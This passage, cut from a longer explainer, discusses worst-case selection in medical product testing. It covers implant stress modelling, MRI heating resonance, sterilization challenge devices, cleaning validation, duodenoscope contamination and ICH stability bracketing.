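Some of these gaps matter less for a ranking than for a prediction. If an engineer enters a stiffness 10% too high for every cage in a simple elastic model, the calculated stresses may be off, but their order will probably stay the same. The mesh, however, can change the order. At a sharp internal corner, such as the root of a tooth on the cage, the calculated stress can keep rising as the mesh gets finer, so a size can come out worst merely because its mesh is finer there. Only nine of the 65 reports included the check that would reveal this. Modellers often simplify the shape to avoid such false peaks, as in 37 of the reports, but Baumann and colleagues noted that this can also remove a feature that really would cause failure.

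Many of the reports also did not simulate every load in the ASTM bench standard for these cages, which calls for compression, combined compression and shear, and torsion. While 92% simulated compression, only 49% simulated compression with shear and 34% torsion. A manufacturer that ranks its cages only under compression has no calculated basis for using the same size in the torsion test.

The reviewers concluded that the gaps made the data unreliable for regulatory decisions in a high percentage of submissions. They did not test whether the manufacturers had picked the wrong cages, so the review shows that documentation was weak but not how often the choice was wrong. FDA did not issue its modelling guidance until September 2016, well into the review period, although most of the guidance's elements were already in textbooks and older standards.

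In a companion survey of 31 people from industry and academia, 26 of the 29 who answered the question (90%) said they validated their models. Baumann and colleagues suggested that some manufacturers may validate without reporting it, or that the survey reached more established organisations than those that made the submissions. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the submission cannot credit validation that it doesn't report.

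### When the middle of the range is the hottest

Strength often changes steadily with size, so the largest or smallest device is a reasonable first guess for the worst case. Heating in an MRI scanner does not change steadily with size. The scanner sends radio waves through the patient, and a metal implant picks them up like a TV antenna, as FDA staff described it in a webinar. The waves drive an electric current along the metal, and at the ends of a long, thin implant the energy passes into the surrounding tissue and heats it.

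How strongly the implant picks up the waves depends on its length relative to the wavelength. A very short rod collects little energy. A rod about half a wavelength long resonates, meaning that the current reflected from each end reinforces the current the scanner is driving, and the heating at the tips rises sharply. In a much longer rod, the currents driven in different parts can partly cancel, so the heating may fall again.

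The wavelength can be estimated from the frequency. A 1.5 tesla scanner works at 64 MHz, where a radio wave in air is 4.7 m long. Water-rich tissue slows the wave by a factor of about nine, which shortens it to roughly 52 cm and puts half a wavelength at 26 cm. FDA's *Assessment of Radiofrequency-Induced Heating in the Magnetic Resonance (MR) Environment* (2016) gives about 25 cm for 1.5 tesla and 12 cm for 3 tesla. For implants between half a wavelength and a full wavelength long, it warns of heating more than twice that of the tissue without an implant. It adds that heating can change significantly when a dimension changes by a tenth of a wavelength, and recommends testing in steps of that size. *A narrative review of current and emerging MRI safety issues* lists the riskiest lengths for leads, the wires that connect devices such as pacemakers to the body:

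| Scanner | Radio frequency | Half a wavelength in the body | Riskiest lead lengths | Recommended test steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 tesla | 64 MHz | About 25 cm | 25–30 cm | 5 cm |
| 3 tesla | 128 MHz | About 12 cm | 10–15 cm | 2.4 cm |
| 7 tesla | 298 MHz | | 5–7 cm | |

Suppose a manufacturer sells metal rods from 10 to 40 cm long and tests only the shortest and longest for use at 1.5 tesla. Heating is expected to peak near 25 cm, so both may stay cool while a mid-length rod heats dangerously. Testing in 5 cm steps would require seven lengths instead of two, and testing in 2.4 cm steps at 3 tesla would require 14.

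The ranking also changes with the scanner's field strength. A 25 cm rod may be the worst case at 1.5 tesla, and a 12 cm rod at 3 tesla. For some lengths, according to the review, the stronger scanner may be safer. FDA's stent guidance therefore recommends testing at every field strength the label will allow. It also recommends considering the combined length of overlapping stents. Two 13 cm stents that overlap by 1 cm form a 25 cm conductor, a length not listed in the catalogue.

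Resonance does not always cause dangerous heating. *MRI following scoliosis surgery* reports tests of spinal rod assemblies between 13 and 43 cm long. The tests showed a critical length at 3 tesla, as the theory predicts, but no assembly warmed by more than 1.3 °C in 15 minutes. Adding two cross-links reduced the heating, although closed electrical loops can increase it. The same paper cites laboratory studies of other orthopaedic implants that heated by up to 9 or 14 °C in the same time. FDA's *Testing and Labeling Medical Devices for Safety* (2023) allows an hour's scan without a cooling break if the tissue next to the device warms by no more than 4 °C in 15 minutes, or 2 °C for sensitive tissue such as the brain. The spinal rods would meet both limits, but the hottest of the other implants would not meet either.

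Size is a better guide when the whole family is much shorter than the resonant length. *Assessment of MRI issues at 3-Tesla for metallic surgical implants* reports that small surgical clips added only 0.1 °C to the background warming, and applies the result to 61 other clips and staples because the tested ones were as large or larger. This worst-case selection by size is convincing because none of the clips comes near a resonant length or forms a large closed loop. FDA's 2023 guidance similarly exempts passive implants from heating tests at up to 3 tesla if they are smaller than 2 cm in every direction, entirely inside the patient, and at least 3 cm from other implants.

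According to the guidance, the worst-case size may differ between heating and the scanner's other hazards. For the magnet's pull on the implant, the worst case is typically the device with the most magnetic material, whatever its length.

### Searching thousands of configurations

A plate system with many lengths, screw positions and screw angles can have too many configurations to test, even in simulation. FDA's 2016 guidance describes how to reduce the number. The manufacturer first tests each factor at its minimum and maximum while holding the others at their average values. Factors that change the heating by less than 5% can then stay fixed. For the remaining factors, the manufacturer draws random combinations, simulates each one, and looks for the hottest.

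The first step, the minimum–maximum comparison, can miss resonance. If the shortest and longest plates heat by the same small amount, comparing them suggests that length does not matter, even if a plate of intermediate length gets much hotter. The guidance describes this comparison as one simple type of sensitivity analysis and permits others. For length, at least, a manufacturer would need to try intermediate values before fixing the dimension.

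The guidance works through an invented fracture plate that comes in lengths from 50 to 250 mm in steps of 5 mm, takes 5 to 20 screws, and uses screws from 15 to 25 mm long. The first step shows that plate width, screw angle and bending of the plate hardly affect the heating, so those stay fixed. The number of random models then comes from

N = 4 / ε²

where ε is the acceptable uncertainty in the average heating. With ε at 10%, N is 400. In the example, the 400 simulated models have an average temperature rise of 3.5 °C. To check that this average is stable, the manufacturer draws 25 subsamples of 16 results each and finds that their averages have a standard deviation of 0.31 °C, which is below the limit of 10% of 3.5 °C.

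A random sample can estimate the average precisely and still miss the maximum, especially when the peak is narrow. The plate has 41 lengths and 16 possible screw counts, which make 656 combinations before screw length is included. If only one of those combinations resonates strongly, 400 random draws have a 54% chance of missing it. If the peak is broader and the hot configurations make up 1% of the models, the chance of missing them all is only 1.8%.

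The highest value found tends to rise as the sample grows, so FDA recommends reporting a fixed percentile instead, such as the 95th or 99th. In the plate example, the manufacturer reports the 99th percentile of the 400 results as the "highest" heating, so about four of the simulated models are hotter than the reported value. The manufacturer can therefore claim that about 99% of the simulated configurations are no worse than that value, but not that no configuration is worse. The example treats every plate length and screw count as equally likely, so the percentage describes the possible designs and does not reflect how often surgeons use each one. In its 2023 guidance, FDA also accepts a percentile based on risk when there are many variables, for instance when a lead can take many paths through the body.

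Leads are hard to cover for this reason. *Complexity of MRI induced heating on metallic leads* describes temperature measurements on 374 set-ups that varied the wire's length, shape, insulation thickness and position in the scanner. The pacemaker leads in the study were 62 cm long. If a lead is too long for the patient, the surgeon may wrap the excess near or around the pacemaker, so the shape that affects heating is only determined during surgery.

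More recent work aims to reduce the computing time for each evaluation. *Roadmap towards Personalized Approaches and Safety Considerations in Non-Ionizing Radiation* (2025) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues that used machine learning to predict the heating of conductive leads at 1.5 tesla, and other groups have done the same for cardiac leads and for the leads of brain stimulators. A trained model could screen many thousands of lead paths in the time that a full simulation needs for a few. But a narrow resonance is easy to miss in the training data too, and a model trained without examples of it may predict a smooth, moderate temperature there. A manufacturer would therefore need to run full simulations or measurements on the configurations with the highest predicted heating, and on some with low predictions that lie near a resonant length.

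The ranking also depends on the patient. *Body Habitus Dominates Solver Choice as a Source of Uncertainty* (2026) found that the patient's build contributes more uncertainty than the choice of simulation software in MRI safety assessments of implants with their own power supply. A manufacturer that searches thousands of lead paths in a single body model may find the worst path for that body but miss a worse one in a patient of a different build.

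## Test articles made harder than any real product

Some manufacturers build a test article that should be a harder test case than anything they sell, instead of ranking a family to find its worst member. They still rely on the dominance assumption, because every real product has to be easier than the article, but they can choose the size of the margin.

### A million spores in the hardest place to reach

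Ethylene oxide is a toxic gas that manufacturers use to sterilize devices that heat or moisture would damage. The international standard for the process, ISO 11135, *Sterilization of health-care products* (2014), defines a product family as a group of products whose characteristics allow them to be sterilized under the same process conditions. The usual target is at most a one-in-a-million chance that a device still carries a living microorganism. Demonstrating this directly at 95% confidence would take a success-run test of about three million devices, and opening each one to look for microbes would ruin it.

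The manufacturer therefore builds a process challenge device, an item with a known resistance to the process. To make one, it might take a real tubing set, put a strip carrying a million bacterial spores (dormant cells with tough coats) in the middle of the longest, narrowest tube, and seal the set in its normal packaging. Health Canada names *Bacillus atrophaeus* as a species commonly used with ethylene oxide. The device's position in the steriliser also matters. According to *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors*, validation has to show that the sterilant reaches the most difficult location in the load as well as in the product.

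The gas kills a roughly constant proportion of the surviving spores in each minute. The D value is the exposure time that kills 90% of them, so a starting population N₀ shrinks after t minutes to an average of

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

In a half cycle, the manufacturer exposes the challenge devices to the gas for half the production time and then tries to grow the spores. If nothing grows, the exposure has cut a million spores to about one or fewer, a reduction of at least six powers of ten. The full cycle lasts twice as long, so it reduces the spores by twelve powers of ten. That leaves an average of 10⁻⁶ survivors from a million spores, or a one-in-a-million chance that any spore survives. ISO uses the term "overkill approach" for a process that reduces the spores by at least twelve powers of ten.

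The table shows the calculation for a D value of 20 minutes, alongside figures for a product that carries 100 natural organisms as resistant as the spores.

| Exposure | Average survivors in the challenge device | Average survivors in the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 60 minutes | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 120 minutes (half cycle) | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 240 minutes (full cycle) | One in a million | One in ten billion |

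The one-in-a-million figure thus applies to the challenge device, and the chance of a surviving organism on the product is far lower. Most natural organisms are also easier to kill than the spores, which widens the margin further.

A single challenge device without growth is weak evidence. If the half cycle left an average of exactly one survivor per device, 37% of devices would show no growth by chance. If twenty devices all show no growth, the upper 95% confidence bound on the average is 0.15 survivors per device. At that bound, the full cycle leaves an average of 0.15² / 1,000,000 survivors per device, or about 2 in 100 million. This calculation assumes the twenty results are independent, but devices in one load share the same cycle, so the manufacturer also needs to repeat the half cycle.

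Testing twenty devices can replace testing three million only because of the exponential formula, and the half cycle provides no data on the second half of the exposure. ISO says the exponential relationship is generally the best description for pure cultures. It would fail if the gas could not reach some organisms. Suppose the gas cannot reach one spore in ten million. A test of twenty challenge devices would miss the problem 14% of the time, and about one in 100,000 products with 100 organisms each would stay contaminated however long the exposure, which is ten times the target rate.

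Test results can also be misleading if the laboratory method cannot revive damaged spores. Health Canada therefore asks for a fractional cycle, one short enough for some spores to survive, to show that the laboratory can recover them.

The challenge device needs a justification. According to *Sustainable EO FAQs*, it has to be at least as hard to sterilize as the natural contamination at the most difficult location in the product. Even with spores tougher than anything on the product, the device can be easier to sterilize than the product if the spore strip sits in an easily sterilized spot.

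### Adding a product to the family

To add a product to a validated family, a manufacturer must show that the product is no harder to sterilize than the challenge device. Engineers compare features that slow the sterilizing gas or shelter microbes, such as tube length and bore, closures, materials, packaging and load density. They also compare the number and resistance of the microbes naturally present on each product. A written comparison may be enough for a shorter version of an existing tubing set made of the same materials and packaged the same way. A new valve or a narrower tube usually requires data.

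A fractional cycle can supply the data. Suppose the manufacturer puts a million spores into each of 20 new products and 20 challenge devices and exposes them together. Spores grow from 14 of the challenge devices and 5 of the new products. The share without growth gives the average number of survivors per item, which is −ln(6/20), or 1.2, for the challenge device and −ln(15/20), or 0.29, for the new product. The exposure therefore reduced the spores by 5.9 powers of ten in the challenge device and 6.5 in the new product. If the two were equally hard to sterilize, chance would produce a gap this large in this direction less than 1% of the time.

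A half cycle would be useless for this comparison because it should kill everything in both. The manufacturer also needs to compare each new product with the original challenge device. If it compares each product only with the one added before it, small increases in difficulty can add up until a product is harder to sterilize than the device meant to represent the family.

A draft third edition of the standard, CEN's *Sterilization of health-care products* (2025), adds guidance on choosing a challenge device, showing that it is appropriate, and judging whether products are equivalent. The final draft entered formal approval in May 2026, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute.

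### Ranking residues in a drug factory

Drug makers often produce several medicines on the same equipment. They have to show that cleaning removes the residue of one before they start the next, and a factory with dozens of products can seldom test them all. Annex 15 of the EU's good manufacturing practice guide allows a manufacturer to validate cleaning on a worst-case product. The manufacturer has to give a scientific rationale for its choice, based on criteria that may include solubility, cleanability, toxicity and potency. It also has to assess the impact of each new product.

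Solubility and cleanability affect how much residue remains, while toxicity and potency determine how much is acceptable. If an insoluble product leaves 20 micrograms on a test area with a limit of 100, and a more soluble one leaves 2 micrograms against a limit of 1, only the second fails. *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026) from PIC/S, the international association of medicines inspectorates, came into force on 1 October and warns of this case. The hardest product to clean may not be the worst case if another has a much lower safe exposure, so a manufacturer may need several worst-case products.

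APIC's *Cleaning validation guide* (2021), from an industry committee for makers of active ingredients, uses the example of an invented factory that handles 55 substances on six sets of equipment. It groups substances that share both equipment and a cleaning method, then picks a worst case in each group. One group has six substances that dissolve in acetone. Higher scores are worse, and the last two columns show the result if a manufacturer adds or multiplies APIC's scores.

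| Substance | Difficulty of cleaning (1–3) | Poor solubility (1–3) | Toxicity (1–5) | Scores added | Scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.1 | 1 | 3 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| E | 2.3 | 1 | 4 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| F | 2.2 | 1 | 2 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| L | 1.9 | 1 | 3 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| M | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| O | 2.8 | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 11.2 |

Adding the scores ranks E first, while multiplying them ranks O first. APIC tests O, the hardest to clean, against the limit calculated for E, the most toxic, rather than combining their scores. The test therefore represents a product that does not exist, one as hard to clean as O and as toxic as E. If O meets that limit, every real product in the group should pass, provided that O leaves the most residue. If the limit is too strict to achieve, APIC suggests treating the most toxic substances as separate groups or giving them their own equipment.

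The difficulty score is an average of answers from operators and supervisors, which APIC calls subjective and wants a scientific rationale to support. A score of 2.8 against 2.5 means that staff find O more troublesome than M. The scores do not measure how much of either stays on the steel, so they do not show that O leaves the most residue.

Weighing the residue is more direct. Song, Canhoto and Walsh (2019), in *Cleaning Process Development*, describe a bench test in which the analyst coats small steel plates with a product, washes them under fixed conditions and weighs what remains. They compared the results for five semi-solid products with how similar plates cleaned in a small manufacturing vessel. The bench results accounted for about 98% of the variation in cleaning in the vessel. Solubility accounted for 37%, viscosity for 24%, and toxicity and potency for none, after adjustment for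 the small sample.

Song and colleagues concluded that manufacturers should stop using the last four criteria to find the hardest product to clean. That makes sense for toxicity, since a poison can rinse off easily. But five products are too few to show whether solubility matters. An adjusted figure of 37% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which is substantial but could easily arise by chance in a sample this small.

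Rankings also go out of date. *Insufficient cleaning validation* (Joos, 2020) describes an inspection finding against a manufacturer that had calculated new exposure limits but kept its old worst-case substance without further justification. For a combination drug, the manufacturer had considered only the active ingredient with the higher dose, assuming that removing it would also remove the other.

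Some manufacturers also make an artificial worst-case residue. *Master Soil Selection for Cleaning Validation of Parts Washers* (Lopolito, Van Houtte and colleagues, 2021) describes a protein factory that wanted an artificial soil harder to remove than any of its own residues. With an alkaline detergent at 80 °C, the real residues came off within 45 minutes. Starch, soy protein and a nutrient broth took less than 5 minutes, so they were too easy to remove. Xanthan gum, a food thickener, took up to 15 minutes at a concentration of 1% and 45 to 60 minutes at 3%, and the factory chose the 3% version. Its margin over the slowest real residue is thin and depends on both the recipe and the detergent. In the paper's broader tests, aluminium phosphate came off only with an acid detergent and egg only with an alkaline one.

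PIC/S asks manufacturers to list in the protocol any other products, processes and equipment that a cleaning validation is meant to cover by bracketing. For process validation, Annex 15 and the PIC/S text differ slightly on what bracketing requires. Under Annex 15, the manufacturer tests only batches at the extremes of a design factor, such as strength or batch size. The PIC/S text calls for "greater emphasis" on the extremes, which leaves room for some testing in between. Annex 15 is under revision, and PIC/S collected comments on the plans until April 2026.

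Both texts also define a worst case as conditions within standard operating procedures that pose the greatest chance of failure. An operator who skips a rinse is outside that definition, so a worst-case soil alone does not cover such mistakes. Annex 15 does list operators among the variable factors to consider, and PIC/S describes manual cleaning as inherently variable. When staff clean off highly toxic products by hand, PIC/S normally expects checks to continue after validation.

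### Duodenoscopes in hospital use

A duodenoscope is a flexible, lighted tube that a doctor passes through the mouth and stomach into the small intestine to treat the bile ducts and pancreas. US doctors use one in more than 500,000 procedures a year, according to FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022). Hospital staff clean and disinfect the scope between patients, which the industry calls reprocessing. Older models had a protective cap glued to the tip, which made the crevices beneath it hard to reach.

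Manufacturers of reusable devices validate their cleaning instructions on deliberately soiled samples. R&D World lists peanut butter, evaporated milk, lard, egg yolk and blood among the test soils for rectal and oesophageal devices. To make the test a worst case, the laboratory can let the soil dry and use the shortest times and lowest temperatures that the instructions allow. A pass shows that the instructions work on that soil when someone follows them on a device in the condition tested.

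In autumn 2013, CDC alerted FDA to a possible link between duodenoscopes and infections with drug-resistant bacteria. The infections occurred even though users followed the manufacturers' reprocessing instructions, according to FDA's *Infections Associated with Reprocessed Duodenoscopes*. The manufacturers revised and validated those instructions, and in October 2015 FDA ordered all three companies that sold duodenoscopes in the United States (Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax) to study contamination in real use.

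The studies sampled scopes after clinical use and reprocessing and cultured the samples for living microbes. According to FDA, the planners assumed a contamination rate below 0.4%. In March 2018, the agency sent all three companies warning letters for failing to provide enough data. In December 2018, FDA reported that up to 3% of samples contained "high-concern" organisms, those more often associated with disease, such as *E. coli*. Up to another 3% had more than 100 colony-forming units of less dangerous organisms, a sign that reprocessing had failed. ACP Gastroenterology's *New data show even higher rates of duodenoscope contamination* (2019) reported that these figures had risen to 5.4% and 3.6%, respectively, by April 2019.

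FDA published the final results for three older models in 2022:

| Model | Samples | Positive for high-concern organisms | Positives expected at a rate of 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympus TJF-Q180V | 859 | 35 (4.1%) | 3.4 |
| Olympus TJF-160F/VF | 850 | 56 (6.6%) | 3.4 |
| Pentax ED-3490TK | 794 | 48 (6.0%) | 3.2 |

The rates are 10 to 16 times the planning assumption, far too large a difference to be due to chance. They measure contamination, not infection, and FDA stressed that the overwhelming majority of procedures are safe.

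All three manufacturers named environmental contamination as a possible cause, which suggests problems with handling and storage after cleaning. Other common causes were mistakes in following the instructions and damage to the scope. In separate studies, hospital staff often had trouble understanding and following the original instructions and could not reprocess the scopes successfully. Wear also contributed. Olympus recalled the TJF-Q180V because its adhesive deteriorates, which can let fluid in or make reprocessing ineffective.

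FDA responded mainly by pushing for a different design. In August 2019 it recommended that hospitals begin moving to partly or fully disposable scopes, and it ordered new studies of models with disposable endcaps. By April 2022 manufacturers had stopped marketing the fixed-endcap models in the United States, and FDA urged hospitals to replace those still in use. Staff did much better with the rewritten instructions for the newer models. An interim count for one of them, Fujifilm's ED-580XT, found high-concern organisms in 2 of 417 samples (0.5%). The final figure, published in June 2022, was 1.1%, which was well below the rate for the older models but more than twice the 0.4% that the planners of the first studies had assumed.

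The field results do not show how much each cause contributed. The infections of 2013 occurred despite correct cleaning, so user error cannot be the whole explanation. But a simple calculation shows how a sound laboratory result could coexist with a rate of 6% in hospitals. Let p be the contamination rate when staff follow the instructions on an undamaged scope, v the share of reprocessings with a serious mistake or a damaged scope, and c the contamination rate in those. The overall rate is

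(1 − v)p + vc

With p at 0.4%, v at 20% and c at 28%, the rate is about 6%. Even if better instructions reduced p to zero, it would still be 5.6%. Using a harder soil in the laboratory tests only the first term.

A manufacturer could study part of the second term in the laboratory by soiling scopes that have been used hundreds of times and giving them to hospital staff with only the printed instructions. That would help to estimate c. But v can be estimated only from hospital data, because it depends on how often mistakes and damage occur there.

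## Bracketing: testing the extremes of a range

Stability testing measures how a medicine's quality changes over time under conditions such as heat, humidity and light. The manufacturer uses the results to set the shelf life, which is how long the medicine should stay within its specification when stored as the label directs.

A medicine sold in several strengths and packs needs a shelf life for each combination, and the manufacturer may have to store and test samples for three years to establish one. With bracketing, the manufacturer saves much of this work by testing only the extremes, such as the weakest and strongest tablets, at every time point of the full design and taking them to represent the rest. *Bracketing and Matrixing Designs for Stability Testing of Drug Substances* (2002) sets out the rules. It is the European Medicines Agency's text of guideline Q1D from the International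 Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical guidelines.

### Twelve of 27 combinations

ICH's example is a product in three strengths and three sizes of polyethylene bottle. With three batches of each strength, and each batch in every size of bottle, there are 27 combinations of batch, strength and bottle. The bracketing design keeps 12 of them, at the four corners of the table:

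| Bottle | 50 mg | 75 mg | 100 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ml | Batches 1, 2, 3 | Not tested | Batches 1, 2, 3 |
| 100 ml | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 500 ml | Batches 1, 2, 3 | Not tested | Batches 1, 2, 3 |

In its examples of matrixing, which also leaves out some time points, ICH uses a schedule of eight time points, at the start and after 3, 6, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36 months. On that schedule, the full design takes 216 tests and the bracketing design takes 96, or 56% fewer. The bracketing design keeps all three batches at each corner, so the study still shows how much batches differ, but it provides no data on the other five configurations.

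Bracketing saves more testing as the number of levels grows, because two factors always have four corners. A product with five strengths, five bottle sizes and three batches of each would need only 12 of its 75 combinations tested. Adding another factor, such as two or more types of cap, doubles the number of corners.

Some of the untested configurations are harder to justify than others. The 75 mg tablet in the 15 ml bottle lies between two tested corners that differ from it only in strength. The 75 mg tablet in the 100 ml bottle differs from every tested configuration in both strength and bottle, so the manufacturer needs two assumptions to cover it. One is that in the 100 ml bottle, the 75 mg tablet lasts at least as long as the worse of the two extreme strengths. The other is that each extreme strength lasts at least as long in the 100 ml bottle as in the worse of the two extreme bottles.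 If L(s, b) is the true shelf life of strength s in bottle b, then

L(75 mg, 100 ml) ≥ min{L(50 mg, 100 ml), L(100 mg, 100 ml)} ≥ the shortest shelf life among the four corners

As with the four corners of the catheter family, the manufacturer doesn't have to know which end of the range is worse. Bracketing works if shelf life rises or falls steadily across the range, or if it is longest in the middle. It fails if the middle does worse than both ends, as with mid-length metal rods in an MRI scanner. Finding the same shelf life at both ends is therefore no evidence that the middle shares it.

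### Conditions for using a bracket

ICH accepts bracketing across strengths where the formulations are identical or closely related. Its examples are capsules filled with different amounts of the same powder blend, tablets pressed from different amounts of the same granulation, and oral solutions that differ only in minor ingredients such as colours or flavours.

In tablets pressed from one granulation, a higher strength means a bigger tablet. If the tablets have the same shape, their surface area grows more slowly than their weight. The 75 mg tablet then has 13% less surface per milligram than the 50 mg tablet, and the 100 mg tablet has 21% less. If moisture or oxygen degrades the drug through the surface, the 75 mg tablet should degrade at a rate between those of the other two.

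When the proportions of drug and other ingredients change with strength, ICH asks for further justification, such as clinical or development batches in which the different strengths showed similar stability. When the strengths contain different excipients (inactive ingredients), it generally advises against bracketing. Suppose only the 75 mg tablet contains a binder with traces of peroxide, which oxidises the drug. The lowest and highest strengths don't contain the binder, so three years of good results from them would not reveal the problem.

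Bracketing suits packs that share one type of container and closure and differ in either size or fill, but not both. A manufacturer can also bracket different closures on the same container if it can justify this, for instance by comparing how fast moisture or gas passes through them.

For any factor, the manufacturer has to show that the levels it tests are the extremes. If it can't, the European Medicines Agency would not consider the design appropriate. In ICH's example, the manufacturer has to demonstrate that the 15 ml and 500 ml bottles are the extremes for stability, even though they are plainly the smallest and largest on the list.

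ICH also limits the shelf life a manufacturer can claim from the results. If the extremes differ in stability, the intermediates are assumed to be no more stable than the least stable extreme. For example, if the small bottle supports 24 months and the large one 36, the middle bottle gets at most 24 months, even if its true shelf life is 30. The rule does not protect patients if the middle bottle lasts only 18 months.

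If the company decides during the study not to sell the 500 ml bottle, it can keep testing that bottle to support the 100 ml size. Under Q1D, it should also commit to post-approval studies of the extremes it does sell.

A manufacturer that becomes worried about the middle sizes during the study can switch to fuller testing if it justifies the change and adjusts the statistical analysis. It then has to continue the fuller testing for the rest of the study. This is practical only if it stored samples of the middle sizes at the start, so storing a few without testing them is a sensible precaution.

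Bracketing generally does not apply to a drug substance, the active ingredient before the manufacturer turns it into a medicine. ICH asks for additional justification for using bracketing with complex delivery systems, in which the drug and device may interact in many ways.

### When the middle bottle is the worst

The smallest and largest bottles need not be the extremes if the number of tablets changes along with the size. Take an invented tablet that weighs 400 mg and fails its specification once it has absorbed 12 mg of water. The manufacturer sells it in three bottles that all let in a little moisture:

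| Bottle | Moisture entering per day | Tablets | Moisture per tablet per day | Time to absorb 12 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 mg | 30 | 0.010 mg | 1,200 days (39 months) |
| Medium | 0.60 mg | 40 | 0.015 mg | 800 days (26 months) |
| Large | 1.5 mg | 500 | 0.003 mg | 4,000 days (11 years) |

The medium bottle lets in twice as much moisture as the small one but holds only a third more tablets, so each tablet takes up 50% more water. The large bottle lets in the most moisture but spreads it over 500 tablets.

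A manufacturer that brackets by bottle size tests the small and large bottles for 36 months, and both pass. It then gives the small, medium and large bottles a shelf life of 36 months, although the tablets in the medium bottle exceed the limit after 26 months. The rule about the least stable extreme doesn't prevent this error, because that extreme is the small bottle, which lasts 39 months.

This problem doesn't arise when only bottle size or only tablet count varies, because the worst pack is then at one end of the range. With 30 tablets in every bottle, the daily moisture per tablet would be 0.010, 0.020 and 0.050 mg, rising with bottle size. With 20, 40 or 80 tablets in the medium bottle, it would be 0.030, 0.015 and 0.0075 mg, falling as the tablet count rises. ICH therefore warns against assuming that the largest and smallest containers are the extremes when size and fill both vary.

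ICH tells manufacturers to compare the features of the packs that may affect stability. Its list includes wall thickness, closure shape, the ratio of surface area to volume, the ratio of headspace (the air above the contents) to volume, and the rate at which water vapour or oxygen gets in per dose. In the invented example, dividing two numbers for each bottle shows that the medium and large bottles are the extremes. A bracket with those two at its ends would cover the small bottle for moisture.

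The daily rates in the example are simplified. As tablets absorb water, the air around them becomes damper, so less moisture enters the bottle. This slows the uptake in all three bottles but doesn't change their order, because the tablets are identical and the air outside is the same. A sachet of drying agent in only some of the bottles could change the order.

The order can also depend on how the medicine degrades. If the damage comes from oxygen sealed into the bottle, the air space per tablet matters more than the leak through the wall, and a half-empty bottle of any size could be the worst. If a liquid medicine reacts with the container, the wall area per millilitre matters, and for bottles of the same shape it is about 3.2 times as high at 15 ml as at 500 ml. A manufacturer therefore has to rank the packs separately for each way the medicine could fail, just as a stent maker has to find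 the worst size for each mechanical test.

Testing an intermediate pack would directly check the ranking, although ICH's example includes no such test. Adding one batch of the 75 mg tablet in the 100 ml bottle would raise the number of tests from 96 to 104. Because stability tests produce measurements, the check can reveal a wrong ranking long before anything fails. In the moisture example, the tablets would have taken up 5.5 mg of water after a year in the medium bottle and 3.7 mg in the small one. Both are far below the 12 mg limit, but a laboratory that can measure a difference of about half a percent of the tablet's weight would see that the medium bottle is outside the range set by the other two.

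### The guideline that replaced Q1D

According to *The Draft ICH Q1 Guideline* (Ermer, 2025), ICH took up stability as its first topic in October 1993. ICH later added separate guidelines on biological products, sensitivity to light, new dosage forms, reduced designs, data evaluation and hot climates. In 2022 it decided to revise the series, and in April 2025 it released a draft that merged the separate texts. RAPS reported that the draft was five times as long as the main stability guideline of 2003.

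ICH adopted the consolidated guideline, Q1, in November 2026 and published it on 26 November. It replaces Q1D and the rest of the series. RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026) reports that the final version makes several changes to the draft, so the draft's wording is only a guide to the new rules.

The American text of the draft, FDA's *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), covers reduced designs in its Annex 1. The core of bracketing is the same as in Q1D, including the definition, the assumption about intermediates and the example with 12 of 27 combinations. The main differences are in where manufacturers may use it and what else they may leave out:

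| Subject | Q1D (2002) | Draft Q1 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological products | Not mentioned | Bracketing across concentrations or fill volumes, with possible exceptions for some complex products and live vaccines |
| Strengths with different proportions of ingredients | Justification needed | Justification and supporting data needed |
| Pack features to compare | Wall, closure, surface, headspace, permeation | Also coatings that touch the product, and the material of the stopper or closure |
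| Credit for intermediates | No more than the least stable extreme | The same |
| Testing only the worst presentation | Not covered | Allowed if the worst case is predictable |
| Dropping quality attributes or storage conditions | Not covered | Allowed on the basis of product knowledge and a risk assessment |

Bracketing can make sense for a biological product such as a protein solution made in a range of concentrations. At high concentration the molecules meet more often and may clump together, while at low concentration the protein that sticks to the container wall is a larger share of the dose. Clumping is therefore likely to be worst at the top of the range and protein loss at the bottom, so if the laboratory checks clumping and protein content against separate limits, testing both ends covers the middle. This holds only if the rest of the formulation stays the same. A middle concentration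 with less of the detergent that prevents clumping could be worse than either end.

Under the draft, bracketing across closures also needs special consideration when the medicine is in a semi-permeable container, which lets water out as well as in. A solution can become too concentrated as it loses water, so the worst-case pack may be the one that loses the most water per millilitre.

### Reductions based on knowledge and risk

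The draft's larger change lets manufacturers reduce testing based on what they already know about the product. The manufacturer must first establish which quality attributes change during storage and under what conditions, using sources such as stress tests, earlier studies and development data. It then assesses the risk of leaving something out. If it can justify the omissions, it can leave out attributes, time points, samples or storage conditions.

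FDA gives the example of solvent residue in a crystalline drug substance. The manufacturer measures the residue when it releases the batch, and the amount can't increase during storage, so repeating the measurement for three years would add nothing. The draft sets a stricter condition for attributes that could change but have been stable so far. If the manufacturer later changes the product, it has to reassess these attributes and may have to put them back into the study.

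A longer example concerns a tablet that has completed its main stability study. The manufacturer has committed to a further study to confirm the shelf life. The main study stores tablets at 25 °C with 60% relative humidity, at 30 °C with 75%, and at 40 °C with 75%, and tests each batch on 17 occasions, counting each storage condition separately. The confirming study needs only eight occasions. It omits the mildest storage condition, because tablets that keep at 30 °C and 75% humidity should also keep in cooler, drier air. It also omits the 9- and 18-month tests and the checks for microbes and water content, because the earlier data give no reason to expect useful results from them.

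The draft also allows worst-case selection for shelf life, in which the manufacturer tests only the presentation it predicts will be least stable. In the family of three strengths and three bottles, testing three batches of a single presentation would take 24 tests, compared with 96 for bracketing and 216 for the full design. Under FDA's text, the product must be well understood and the worst case predictable. The manufacturer then infers from product knowledge that the other presentations will be at least as stable.

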